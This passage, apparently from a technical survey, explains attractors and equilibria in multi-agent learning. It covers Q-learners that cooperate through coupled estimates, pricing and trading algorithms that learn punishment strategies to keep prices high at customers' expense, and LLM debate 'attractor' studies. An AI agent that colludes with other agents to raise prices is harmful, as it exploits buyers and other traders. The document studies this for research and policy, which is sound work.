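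In the stag hunt with random pairing, T = 0.2 moves the border from 75 to about 83 per cent, and a population above it settles at about 99 per cent stag hunters instead of 100. Above about T = 0.28, the stag attractor disappears and every starting population ends up mostly hunting hare. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) reports a related pattern from numerical experiments on large games. Q-learning has a single resting state when exploration is high enough, but below a critical rate its behaviour varies with the game and can include several resting states.

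### When is there a landscape?

People often picture an attractor as the bottom of a valley and its basin as the land that drains into it. This picture suits a single model in training, which moves downhill on a fixed loss surface. In a group, each learner has its own loss surface, which changes shape as the other learners change their behaviour.

Potential games do have a common surface, the potential, which changes by exactly a player's gain or loss when that player alone switches action. Leonardos and Piliouras show that smooth Q-learners in such a game always climb the potential plus a bonus for randomness, measured by entropy. As in the shared service, though, the surface's height does not measure the group's welfare. One potential for the two-player stag hunt is 3 when both hunt hare, 1 when both hunt stag and 0 when they differ, so the higher peak is at the worse equilibrium.

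*Agentic Markets* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025), a survey of learning agents that set prices and place bids, gives a test for games with smooth payoffs. Such a game is a potential game if, for every pair of learners, a small change by either one has the same effect on the other's gradient. In the shared service, this effect is −1 in both directions, so the condition holds.

Now suppose one learner chooses a number x and earns xy, while the other chooses y and earns −xy. The effects are +1 and −1, so no common surface exists. The first learner's gradient is y and the second's is −x. If both follow their gradients in very small steps, each always moves uphill on its own surface, but the point (x, y) travels round a circle forever. A slightly different start gives a slightly different circle, and the pair stays on that circle instead of moving towards the first, so neither circle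 is an attractor.

A cycle can also be an attractor. In a game devised by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, two players each choose one of three positions on a ring. The first earns 1 by matching the second, and the second earns 1 by being one position ahead of the first. Whoever is earning nothing can gain by moving, which leaves the other with nothing, so the pair cycles through six joint states. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that this cycle is an attractor under the replicator equation. Bichler and colleagues cite work arguing that chaos, in which tiny differences between starting points grow until prediction fails, may be the norm in complicated games with many players.

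### States that last a long time and then end

A group of learners can stay put for a long time without having reached an attractor. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) give an example in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*. Two Q-learners played a prisoner's dilemma in which each received a reward of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. When only one defected, the defector received 5 and the cooperator 0. The learning rate was 0.01, and the discount factor, the weight on future rewards, was 0.8.

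In one run, the learners started with cooperation probabilities of 90 and 70 per cent and soon seemed to settle on mutual cooperation, where they stayed for about two million steps. Then cooperation broke down, and the pair eventually entered a permanent oscillation. The cooperative phase was metastable, meaning it lasted a very long time without being an attractor. With a discount factor of 0.97, a deterministic model of the same learners stays near full cooperation for longer than any simulation could feasibly run, although this is not a resting state of its equations.

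The smooth Q-learning equation instead predicts that the pair will settle within a few hundred steps into a single resting state, in which each learner cooperates about 23 per cent of the time. The equation in effect assumes that a learner updates its estimate for every action in every round. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the estimate for the action just taken, so the estimate for a rarely taken action can stay out of date for a long time. Goll and colleagues trace the oscillation to the same cause. While one learner mostly defects, its estimate for cooperation catches up slowly. When it starts to cooperate more, the other learner's estimate for defection rises quickly, so the other learner defects and the roles swap. In their model, this loop replaces the stable resting state once the discount factor exceeds about 0.75, unless the two learners start exactly alike.

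Their experiments also suggest that a joint state includes more than the group's current behaviour, because the future of these two learners depends on four value estimates as well as two probabilities of cooperating. When the estimates started near 25 instead of near 0, with the same starting behaviour, the long cooperative phase did not occur. Calculating a basin for real learners therefore means including whatever they store.

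### No rule reaches equilibrium in every game

Hart and Mas-Colell showed that no uncoupled learning rule, meaning one in which players ignore one another's payoffs, can guarantee that players settle at a Nash equilibrium instead of cycling. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) drops the restriction to uncoupled rules. The rules it considers may use every player's payoffs and need not improve anyone's score. They only have to be continuous, deterministic and memoryless, so that the current joint state alone determines the next one.

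The theorem's strict standard of convergence requires a rule's chain recurrent states to be exactly the Nash equilibria. A joint state is chain recurrent if the group can return to it with occasional nudges, however small the limit on their size. Milionis and colleagues prove that for at least one game, no rule meets this standard. In such a game, every rule has starting states from which the players cycle, converge to something that is not an equilibrium, or leave an equilibrium.

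The proof uses the shape of the set of equilibria. The game is a variant of rock-paper-scissors for two players with three actions each, and its equilibria form a closed loop in a four-dimensional space of joint states. If a rule met the standard, the loop would be an attractor whose basin was the entire space. But an attractor with that basin must share certain topological features with the space, including having no holes, and the loop has a hole. Some starting points must therefore lie outside the basin.

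This does not mean that learning usually fails. The game is degenerate, meaning its payoffs have exact coincidences that a small random change would remove. For every nondegenerate game, Milionis and colleagues construct a rule that meets the standard. The rule moves play straight toward one particular equilibrium and slows to a stop wherever no player can gain by changing strategy. But someone must find that equilibrium first, and no efficient general method for doing so is known, so the rule is of little use to learners. The theorem also does not cover rules that involve randomness, some of which reach approximate equilibria.

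The impossibility result for deterministic rules still holds when "equilibrium" is relaxed to include every state in which no player could gain more than a small fixed amount, up to about 0.09 on payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This relaxed version covers a range of games around the original one, so it does not depend on exact coincidences.

### Sink equilibria

If Nash equilibria don't describe where learners end up, sink equilibria may. They are defined using a diagram called the preference graph, which has a point for every combination of definite actions. An arrow runs from one combination to another wherever one player could gain by making that switch alone. A sink equilibrium is a set of points that no arrow leaves and in which every point can be reached from every other by following arrows.

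The stag hunt's graph has four points. Arrows lead from each mismatched pair to both matched ones, and none leads out of "both stag" or "both hare", so each is a sink equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma has one, mutual defection. In Shapley's game the sink equilibrium is the loop of six joint states. Hakim and colleagues show that a computer can find all the sink equilibria in time nearly proportional to the size of the full payoff table, whereas Nash equilibria are hard to compute.

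Biggar and Shames proved in 2023 that every attractor of the replicator equation contains at least one sink equilibrium, so the number of attractors is finite. Biggar and Papadimitriou disproved Biggar and Shames's conjecture that each attractor contains exactly one sink equilibrium and that every sink equilibrium lies in an attractor. They found counterexamples in games with two players and in games with three or more. If the conjecture were true, the arrows would be enough to count a game's attractors.

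Part of the three-player counterexample is easy to follow. Each player chooses 0 or 1, and all three earn 1 if an odd number of them choose 1, and nothing otherwise. From 000, any one player can gain by switching to 1, and after that nobody in this small game wants to switch again. No path of single switches leads from 000 to 111. But learners can all change their probabilities at once. If each chooses 1 with the same probability w, the replicator equation becomes

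ẇ = w(1 − w)(2w − 1)²

The right side is never negative. From just above 0, w rises towards 1/2, and from just above 1/2 it rises to 1. Any attractor that contains 000 must also contain 111. In the full game, extra actions place 000 in one sink equilibrium and 111 in another, so two sink equilibria share a single attractor. This route isn't in the graph because the graph includes only switches by one player at a time between definite actions.

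Biggar and Papadimitriou also found a condition under which a sink equilibrium of a two-player game gives an attractor exactly. In every two-by-two part of the game where three of the four combinations belong to the sink equilibrium and one does not, the payoffs must not push the players outwards too strongly. A program can check this condition quickly, and potential games, zero-sum games and Shapley's game all satisfy it.

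The strict definition of an attractor can also give an unhelpful answer. Biggar and Papadimitriou describe a game in which one action dies out whenever every action starts with some probability, so play approaches a smaller set of joint states. Yet the only attractor is the whole space, because play that starts with some action at almost zero probability can take arbitrarily long to reach that set. Large groups are hard to analyse in practice. A hundred agents with two actions each have about 10³⁰ joint states, and even basic questions about sink equilibria are computationally intractable for many games with compact descriptions.

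### "Attractor-like basins" in conversations

Researchers who study language models also use these words, but more loosely. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. In self-play, both debaters were copies of the same model, one assigned to support a statement and the other to oppose it. Software turned each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, and the researchers subtracted the average for each topic. They then compared the resulting lists for the final replies.

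Conversations began in a shared region and drifted apart over the turns, towards a different region for each model. The same happened when the debaters had neutral roles, and when the researchers ran a selection of debates three times, the repeats ended in similar places. When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6 per cent closer together than the two models' self-play endpoints. Claude Haiku moved about 27 per cent of the way towards its partners' regions, while GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67 per cent. Claude Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku already did in self-play.

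Ko and Geiping measured how separate the regions were by taking the average squared distance between one model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model, then dividing it by the spread of the first model's own endpoints. They read a score above 1 as separation, and all eight models scored between 1.50 and 4.08. But the score can't fall below 1, because the average squared distance between two clusters equals the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres. Two clusters with equal spread and the same centre would score 2, and four of the models scored less than that. The diverging trajectories and the repeated runs are better evidence that each model has a characteristic place to end up.

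Ko and Geiping call these regions "attractor-like basins" and say the term is an analogy. A mathematical attractor draws the system back from every nearby starting point. The debates on a given topic all opened with the same neutral statement, so they did not directly test for this. A direct test would start one model's self-play from many different transcripts, including some typical of another model, and check which ones led back to the first model's usual region. Debates between different models are not such a test, because replacing a debater changes both the conversation's position and the rule that moves it.

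Twenty turns is also a short run for showing that a conversation has settled, since two simple Q-learners can go two million steps without changing and then change. The 384 numbers describe only one reply, but the next reply depends on the whole transcript, so two conversations with the same 384 numbers can develop differently.

Some related findings are closer to the strict meaning. Ko and Geiping cite an experiment in which a model repeatedly paraphrased its own output and settled into alternating stably between two states. They also cite Anthropic's report that over 90 per cent of open-ended conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved through philosophy and mutual gratitude to a "spiritual bliss" state of symbolic messages. Neither these conversations nor the debates gave the models a payoff to improve, so they can show that models drift into characteristic states, but not that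 optimisation keeps a group in a bad one.

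## Can learners settle on an outcome that is not an equilibrium?

In simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, pairs of simple Q-learners often spend most of their time cooperating, even though each is trying to raise its own score and defecting pays more whatever the other player does. They keep no record of past play, so neither can reward or punish the other. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, attribute the cooperation to spontaneous coupling, a statistical link between the learners' value estimates that arises because their payoffs depend on each other's actions.

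### One cycle, traced by hand

In Banchio and Mantegazza's version of the game, two players each have two dollars and decide whether to invest them in a shared pool (cooperate) or keep them (defect). The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. If g is 1.8, each gets 3.6 when both invest and 2 when neither does. When only one invests, the investor gets 1.8 and the other player gets 3.8. Defecting therefore pays 0.2 more whatever the other player does.

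Suppose the players, Row and Column, are epsilon-greedy Q-learners with a learning rate of 0.1 that estimate only the immediate payoff of each action. They have been cooperating for some time. When Row experimented with defecting, Column was usually cooperating, which earned Row 3.8, so Row's estimate for defecting has risen to just below its estimate for cooperating. Column has experimented less.

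| | Row's estimate: cooperate | Row's estimate: defect | Column's estimate: cooperate | Column's estimate: defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.55 | 3.53 | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| After round 1 (Row explores and defects, Column cooperates) | 3.55 | 3.56 | 3.38 | 3.30 |
| After round 2 (Row defects, Column cooperates) | 3.55 | 3.58 | 3.22 | 3.30 |
| After round 3 (both defect) | 3.55 | 3.42 | 3.22 | 3.17 |
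| After round 4 (both cooperate) | 3.56 | 3.42 | 3.26 | 3.17 |

Row's experiment in round 1 makes defecting look slightly better than cooperating, so Row defects again in round 2. Column earns only 1.8 in each of these rounds. By the end of round 2, its estimate for cooperating has fallen below its estimate for defecting, so it defects in round 3. Both learners then earn 2, far less than their estimates for defecting. Those estimates drop, and both learners cooperate again in round 4. Row's estimate for cooperating stayed at 3.55 while Row was defecting, because a Q-learner updates only the estimate for the action it takes.

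Renewed cooperation lasts only if both learners return to it at about the same time. If Row had cooperated alone in round 4, it would have earned 1.8, and its estimate for cooperating would have fallen to 3.38. That is below its estimate of 3.42 for defecting, so Row would have defected again in round 5.

### Independent experiments, shared errors

Row and Column decide independently when to explore, but each round's payoffs depend on both actions, so a single round can move both learners' estimates in the same direction. Mutual defection lowers both estimates for defecting, and mutual cooperation usually raises both estimates for cooperating. The learners therefore tend to switch together.

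This distorts what each of them learns. Row mostly cooperates when Column is cooperating too, so its estimate for cooperating stays near 3.6. Once Row settles on defecting, Column soon does the same, and Row's estimate for defecting moves towards 2. Row is in effect comparing mutual cooperation with mutual defection, but it cannot choose between those by itself. While Column cooperates, Row gets 3.6 for cooperating and 3.8 for defecting, and while Column defects, it gets 1.8 for cooperating and 2 for defecting.

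The error lasts because exploration is rare. At a 10 per cent exploration rate, a learner tries the less favoured action in only one round in 20, so during mutual defection its estimate for defecting falls quickly while its estimate for cooperating hardly changes. Goll and colleagues found that similarly out-of-date estimates made their Q-learners oscillate.

To analyse the cycle, Banchio and Mantegazza replaced the random play with equations for its average motion, which are accurate when updates are small and frequent. For two learners that start with identical estimates, they prove that cooperation can persist only if the exploration rate satisfies

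ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g)

With g at 1.8 the limit is two-thirds, far above the 10 per cent or less that researchers normally use. With g at 1.2 it is about 18 per cent. At or above the limit, every such start leads to mutual defection. Below it, some starting estimates lead to mutual defection and others lead to a state in which each learner's two estimates are equal and both learners keep switching between the actions. By the formula, learners in this state prefer cooperation about 99 per cent of the time when g is 1.8 and exploration is 10 per cent. This outcome is settled but is not a Nash equilibrium, because either player would earn more by always defecting while the other played as before.

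Learners that start with different estimates are harder to analyse because the equations can become chaotic. In simulations, however, such pairs stay near a similar state, and the share of time they spend cooperating is close to what the formula gives. The simulated learners had a discount factor of 0.9, so they were not strictly short-sighted. But because they had no memory of past play, the discounted term was the same for every action and gave them no reason to cooperate now for the sake of later payoffs. The equations also leave out random fluctuations, which may matter. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) cites work in which fluctuations help Q-learners to cooperate.

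### Equal update speeds remove the coupling

Now suppose that after every round Row could work out what its other action would have earned, and updated both estimates. Defecting always earns 0.2 more, so the gap between Row's two estimates would move a tenth of the way towards 0.2 each round, whatever Column did. Once Row's estimate for defecting was the higher of the two, it would stay higher.

Banchio and Mantegazza prove this more generally, in a model that covers Q-learning and several other standard algorithms. A learner that updates all its actions at the same speed learns to play a dominant action if it has one, whatever algorithms the other players use. They also show that in any prisoner's dilemma, some combinations of unequal speeds produce coupling, so coupling is not limited to epsilon-greedy exploration.

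A learner needs a good model of its environment to work out what an untried action would have earned. Another way to equalise the speeds is to make larger updates for actions the learner rarely takes. EXP3, a standard algorithm that observes only its own payoffs, does this by dividing each payoff by the probability of choosing the action that earned it.

### When the players are sellers

Cooperation between Row and Column benefits them both and affects nobody else. Banchio and Mantegazza also analyse two sellers that have no costs and can each charge either 0.5 or 2. Demand is 3 minus the lower price, and buyers choose the cheaper seller or split equally if the prices match. Each seller earns 1 if both charge 2, and 0.625 if both charge 0.5. If only one charges 0.5, it earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing. The sellers therefore face the same prisoner's dilemma as the two shops described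 earlier.

When both sellers charge 2, their combined profit is 2 instead of 1.25. Their customers buy 1 unit instead of 2.5 and pay four times as much per unit. The customers' benefit, measured as what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay, falls from 3.125 to 0.5. The error in the sellers' estimates therefore raises their profit by 0.75 and reduces the customers' benefit by 2.625.

Short-sighted sellers that update only their estimate for the price they charged can settle on either price, depending on their starting estimates, but those that update their estimates for both prices always settle on 0.5. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes had already found the same contrast in simulations with 100 possible prices, and Banchio and Mantegazza's theorems explain it.

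*Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) reports a more direct test. Coupling requires the same learners to keep meeting, so the experiment compared learners with fixed partners to learners whose partners changed. Among plain Q-learners, fixed partners raised the study's outcome index by 0.31 (interval 0.27 to 0.34). Among learners that update every action at once, which should not couple, fixed partners lowered it by 0.04. Both results fit the theory. But the theory also predicts that learners of this second type will end up with prices near the Nash equilibrium, and they did not, so coupling is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

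### Traders with memory

The Q-learners in the examples so far keep only their value estimates from earlier rounds. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) gave their learners a short memory of prices and put them in a simulated financial market.

In each period of the simulation, two speculators know what a short-lived asset will be worth at the end of the period and place orders to buy or sell it. A noise trader places random orders. A market maker observes only the combined order and sets a price that rises with it. "Information-insensitive" investors buy when the price is below the asset's usual value and sell when it is above.

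The speculators are in much the same position as two users of the shared service. Each order moves the price against both of them, so at the Nash equilibrium they trade more than is best for the pair. If each cut its orders to three-quarters of that level, and the price reacted to orders in the same way as before, their combined profit would rise by an eighth, to the most a cartel could earn.

The speculators were Q-learners with 15 possible order sizes and a discount factor of 0.95. Each chose its order based on the asset's current value, its previous value and the previous price. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each market setting, and ended each one only when no learner's strategy had changed for a million periods. This took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. They placed average profits on a scale where 0 is the profit in the single-period Nash equilibrium and 1 is the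 profit of a perfect cartel.

Profits were above the Nash level at every amount of noise tested, and were highest when noise was very low or very high. With many information-insensitive investors and little noise, the average score was about 0.75, which means profits were about 10 per cent above the Nash level.

In nearly all sessions with little noise, the speculators ended up using price triggers. They normally traded cautiously, but after an unusually large price movement both traded aggressively in the next period, which cost them both money. Dou and colleagues tested this by adding unexpected orders to the market. An extra order of about 0.25 per cent of a speculator's usual order brought no reaction on average. Orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent all brought reactions of similar size, as one would expect from a trigger with a threshold. When the researchers removed the previous price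 from the speculators' memory, the excess profit disappeared, which is good evidence that the triggers were sustaining it.

Price triggers keep the speculators close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, because trading more now leads to losses later. In numerical tests, no small change of strategy would have been more profitable.

### "Artificial stupidity"

When the market is very noisy, a price movement reveals little about what the other speculator did, so triggers do not work. The learners in the noisy market did not react to the unexpected orders, but they still traded cautiously and earned more than the Nash profit. Dou and colleagues attribute this to "artificial stupidity", their term for a bias in how the learners handle luck.

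An example shows how the bias arises. Suppose a large order either earns 30 or loses 10, with equal probability, while a small order always earns 9. The large order is better, earning 10 on average. A learner that starts with correct estimates, has a learning rate of 0.1 and does not explore will try the large order first. If it earns 30, the estimate rises to 12. The learner keeps placing large orders, and further results pull the estimate back down. But if the order loses 10, the estimate falls to 8, so the learner switches to small orders and gets no more results from large orders that could correct the estimate.

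Noise affects large orders more, so learners are more likely to abandon them after bad luck. Exploration does not correct this in the noisy market, even though each order size received over a million random trials on average before exploration ended. One likely reason is the fixed learning rate of 0.01, which puts about 63 per cent of the weight on the latest hundred trials, too few to average out so much noise. Because both speculators use the same algorithm, they develop the same bias, and each profits from the other's smaller orders.

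To distinguish the bias from price triggers, Dou and colleagues forced one speculator to trade more for a single period. Whether the market had little noise or a lot, that speculator earned more in that period and the other earned less. With little noise, both then traded aggressively and lost money. With a lot of noise, the other speculator did not react, and the first speculator went back to its old strategy. It could have earned more by continuing to trade more, so the state was not a Nash equilibrium. They classify it as an experience-based equilibrium, in which each learner's estimates are right for the actions it takes but can be wrong for the ones it avoids.

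The results of varying the discount factor support the same distinction. Learners that gave more weight to the future earned more when triggers sustained the profits, but the discount factor made little difference when the bias sustained them.

These profits come from other traders. With little noise, each speculator earned about 54 on average, and the information-insensitive investors lost about 108. With high noise, the speculators earned about the same, but those investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20. Informed speculators also profit at the Nash equilibrium, where they would have earned about 49 each with little noise, so most of the profit is not caused by their excess caution. The caution also makes the market less liquid, and prices reflect less of what the speculators know.

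*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points to the wider risk that learners sharing training data or an underlying model will make the same errors. Markets can work well even when individual traders are naive, but the argument for this assumes that their errors are independent, and a market may not cope with correlated ones.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling these results "collusion", because the word implies a secret agreement and the study's abstract rules out any agreement or intent. The two mechanisms may call for opposite remedies. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting trading algorithms' memory might prevent price triggers but worsen the learning bias.

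### Learners that avoid dominated actions

Some learners provably avoid the coupling trap. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, define a broad class of them that rarely take actions with a consistently poor record. An action is δ-empirically dominated if some other action would have earned strictly more in all but a fraction δ of the rounds so far. A learner is domination-avoiding if, for any η above zero, there is some δ above zero such that in the long run it takes δ-empirically dominated actions in at most a fraction η of rounds. This must hold whatever the other players do.

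Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma is empirically dominated from the first round, because defecting would have earned more in every round. The coupled Q-learners still cooperate, so they are not domination-avoiding.

Iterated elimination removes every dominated action from a game, then every action that is dominated in the smaller game that remains, and so on until no dominated actions are left. Nisan and Zerah's main theorem is that if all players in a finite game are domination-avoiding, the share of rounds in which they take any eliminated action falls to zero. The proof follows the same steps as the elimination. Players first give up the actions that are always worse than some alternative. Other actions may have been worth taking only against those, so they now perform poorly too, and the players give them up next.

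The theorem rules out lasting high prices in a standard pricing model. Two identical sellers choose prices from a fixed list, and most buyers, but not all, choose the cheaper seller (logit demand). Iterated elimination removes every price more than two steps on the list from the Nash equilibrium price, so domination-avoiding sellers almost always charge within two steps of it in the long run. The equilibrium price is about 1.47 with a unit cost of 1 and the model's usual settings.

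Many standard algorithms are domination-avoiding, including EXP3 if it restarts with ever longer time horizons, multiplicative weights with a learning rate that shrinks over time, and fictitious play, in which a player best-responds to the other players' past behaviour.

The theorem does not help when people want a dominated action. If assistants sharing a rate-limited service face a prisoner's dilemma, domination-avoiding learning guarantees that they will all request heavily. In the stag hunt no action is dominated, so the theorem does not predict which equilibrium the hunters will reach. Noise also limits the theorem, because the definition counts how often an action does worse, not by how much. In a noisy market, a cautious order will turn out better than an aggressive one in many rounds even if it earns less on average, so a domination-avoiding trader need not abandon it.

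### Low regret is not enough

Learners with vanishing regret converge to the Nash equilibrium in many Cournot games, as Shi and Zhang proved. But Nisan and Zerah show that vanishing regret does not rule out high prices when sellers compete on price. In the version of the pricing model they use, sellers have no costs and every buyer buys from one of them. At equilibrium, the price is 2 and each seller earns 1.

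Suppose both sellers charge 10 in ten of every eleven rounds, and both charge 100 in the other. They split the customers equally every time, so each earns an average of about 9.1 per round. A seller that committed to a fixed price could earn at most about 8.6, by charging around 95 and making nearly all its sales in the rounds when its rival charged 100. So neither seller has any regret, although both always charge at least five times the equilibrium price.

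Nisan and Zerah prove that such patterns exist however high the lowest price is, and that learners with vanishing regret can follow them. But they had to construct the pattern, and when they simulated two common no-regret algorithms in the standard pricing model for a million rounds, both settled at the competitive price. The proof shows that low regret does not guarantee competitive prices, but it does not imply that typical no-regret learners will fail to reach them.

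External regret measures how much more a learner would have earned by always playing the best single action. Internal regret is stricter because it measures how much more the learner would have earned by replacing one action with another every time it took the first. In the rounds when both sellers charge 10, each earns 5, but a seller that charged 8 in just those rounds would have earned about 7, so both have high internal regret. Nisan and Zerah prove that every learner whose internal regret vanishes is domination-avoiding.

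### Why far-sighted learners escape the theorem

In well-known pricing experiments, Q-learners that remember the last round's prices reach high prices and keep them high by responding to price cuts. Nisan and Zerah prove that if a learner distinguishes a finite number of situations and runs a separate domination-avoiding algorithm in each, the combined learner is still domination-avoiding. Memory alone therefore does not explain why the theorem does not cover these Q-learners.

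These Q-learners differ because they add expected future payoffs to the immediate one. A Q-learner may find that cutting its price earns more now but leads to a state in which both sellers charge low prices. It then keeps its price high, even though a cut would have earned more in nearly every past round. A domination-avoiding learner cannot do this, because its definition counts only immediate payoffs.

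Nisan and Zerah regard this as the main limitation of their result, which they expect not to apply to sufficiently capable learners. A short-sighted learner that cooperates through coupling would earn more by defecting, and would do so if its estimates were better. For a far-sighted learner, a high price can be the correct choice. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that in 36 per cent of simulations with such learners, the learned punishments made one-period price cuts unprofitable.

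## How does this differ from collusion?

Lawyers, economists and computer scientists each define collusion differently, so sellers that learn to keep prices high without communicating are colluding under some definitions but not others.

In law, collusion is an agreement. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) gives the example of two merchants who meet in a tavern and plan to raise their prices together. US law has banned such deals for well over a century, on the assumption that prices will stay fair without them.

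Economists define collusion by the firms' strategies. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) adopts Joseph Harrington's definition, which requires "a reward-punishment scheme" that gives firms a reason to keep prices above the competitive level. Each colluding seller charges a high price because its rivals would respond to a price cut with cuts of their own. Sellers that charge high prices by mistake are not colluding under this definition, because they could earn more by cutting their prices.

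The third definition depends on who gains and who loses. Hammond and colleagues use it when they describe collusion as cooperation where people want competition. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) combines it with the economists' definition, so that agents collude if they use punishment to earn more than they would at the Nash equilibrium and this leaves a third party worse off. The third-party condition matters because punishment can also support useful cooperation. Two assistants that share a rate-limited service might each limit their requests only as long as the other does. Their strategies would resemble a cartel's, but both users would gain and nobody would lose.

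| Case | Agreement? | Strategies that punish undercutting? | Gain at outsiders' expense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit cartel | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Learned punishment among sellers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Spontaneous coupling among sellers | No | No | Yes |
| Ordinary overuse of a shared service | No | No | No |

Overuse of a shared service is close to the opposite of a cartel, whose members gain because each holds back. The optimisers lose because each takes as much as it profitably can.

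Learned punishment and spontaneous coupling (the statistical link between value estimates that keeps some short-sighted learners cooperating) can produce the same prices, so telling them apart requires an experiment.

### Two sellers that learned to punish

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Calvano and colleagues put two Q-learning sellers in the standard pricing model that Nisan and Zerah later analysed. Each seller had a cost of 1 per unit and chose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the one-shot Nash price of about 1.47 to just above 1.92, the price that would maximise their combined profit.

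Each seller chose from 15 prices and remembered both sellers' prices from the previous period. It therefore had 3,375 value estimates to learn, one for each price in each of the 225 possible situations. The discount factor was 0.95. The sellers began by pricing at random and gradually explored less. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and ended a session when neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. In the middle of the range of settings, reaching that point took 850,000 periods on average.

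Calvano and colleagues scored profits from 0 (Nash) to 1 (cartel), a scale that Dou and colleagues later used for traders. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, the average score ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. In the setting they studied most closely it was 0.85, so each seller earned about 44 per cent more than at the Nash equilibrium. The score fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

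To find out why neither seller cut its price, the researchers forced one to do so. For one period, it charged the price that would earn it the most against its rival's current price, then returned to its learned strategy. The rival, which followed its own learned strategy throughout, cut its price in the next period. Prices then climbed back gradually, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the cut left the forced seller worse off overall.

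Under the experiment's demand formula, each seller earns about 0.32 per period if both charge 1.78. A seller that cuts its price to 1.62 earns about 0.35 in that period. In the next period, the rival drops its price to about 1.54 and the first seller charges only slightly more, so the first seller earns about 0.25. It therefore loses more than twice as much in the first period of punishment as it gained from the price cut.

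After being forced to make a small price cut, the seller lowered its price further in the next period, even though its rival's last price was still high. If it had only been returning to its usual price, it would have raised the price instead. The further cut makes sense if the seller's learned strategy already allowed for the coming price war.

Two controls support this reading. When the sellers had no memory of past prices, and so could not punish a cut, their profits were only slightly above the Nash level. When the discount factor was 0.35, so that future losses counted for little, the score fell to 0.16. Some of that remaining gain may come from the limited set of permitted prices, because sellers that rounded the Nash price up to the next permitted price would score about 0.12.

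The learned strategies were close to an equilibrium but often not exactly one. In about half of the sessions, each seller's prices were a best response to the other's strategy. On average, a seller gave up only about 0.2 per cent of the profit it could have earned by responding perfectly.

### The objection: too slow and too similar

Calvano and colleagues concluded that their findings should probably "ring an alarm bell" for competition policy. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) argues that the alarm was premature.

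Their first objection is that the sellers learn too slowly for the prices they settle on to have much effect on their discounted profits. With a discount factor of 0.95, profits after period 165 make up less than 0.1 per cent of a seller's discounted total, but learning takes at least 400,000 periods. During the first 165 periods, the sellers choose almost every price at random. They earn more than the Nash profit, but only because the list of prices they can choose from averages 1.70. If the list were centred on the Nash price, random pricing would earn 22 per cent less than the Nash profit.

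Calvano and colleagues conceded that learning would take years even if each period lasted only a few minutes. But they argued that prices start to rise long before learning ends, and that firms could train their algorithms in simulation first. Den Boer and colleagues doubt that simulation would work, because a firm can learn what its customers will pay only by selling to them.

The figure of 165 periods overstates the problem in one respect. A firm that changes its prices every five minutes does not discount profits by 5 per cent over five minutes, and the discount factor in its learning rule need not match the firm's own. But the practical objection still holds for plain Q-learning, because at that speed 850,000 periods last about eight years, and the firm would charge random prices for much of that time.

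Slow learning is a weaker objection for some algorithms than for others. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023), a reply to critics, cites work by Frick in which a different type of learner acquired punishment strategies much faster than Q-learning. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) cites experiments in which Q-learners and language models reached high prices much sooner when they started with pre-trained strategies.

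The second objection is that the two sellers were too similar. They used the same algorithm, settings and price list, and started at the same moment. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* argues that this much synchronisation "suggests the need for an explicit cartel agreement".

Each seller would also have a reason to switch to another algorithm. den Boer and colleagues replaced one Q-learner with a version of EXP3 and measured total discounted profit on the same scale from Nash to cartel, with a discount factor of 0.9999. Two Q-learners scored 0.49 each. If one seller switched to EXP3, it scored 0.62 and its rival scored 0.26. If both switched, each scored 0.37. The choice of algorithm is therefore a prisoner's dilemma in which switching to EXP3 is defection.

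Calvano and colleagues did not test different types of algorithm against each other and listed this as an open question. But firms can end up with the same algorithm without agreeing to, for example by buying the same popular product.

The third objection is that a price war after a forced cut does not prove the sellers are in a collusive equilibrium. den Boer and colleagues simulated a version with only two prices, high and low, so that they could list every possible strategy. In 41 per cent of 1,000 runs, both sellers learned to charge the high price if their prices had matched in the previous period and the low price if they had differed. In another 2.4 per cent, both learned to respond to any cut by charging the low price permanently. These were the only two equilibria with punishment, so more than half of the runs ended without one. Yet by the end both sellers were charging the high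 price about 75 per cent of the time.

They also give an example of how the forced cut can mislead. Suppose sellers A and B each charge the low price only after A has undercut B. If an experimenter forces A to cut its price, both charge the low price in the next period and the high price after that, and A loses money. This looks like mutual punishment, but A never reacts to a cut by B, so B could undercut A in every period and earn more. The pair is therefore not in equilibrium, which a separate test forcing B to cut would have shown.

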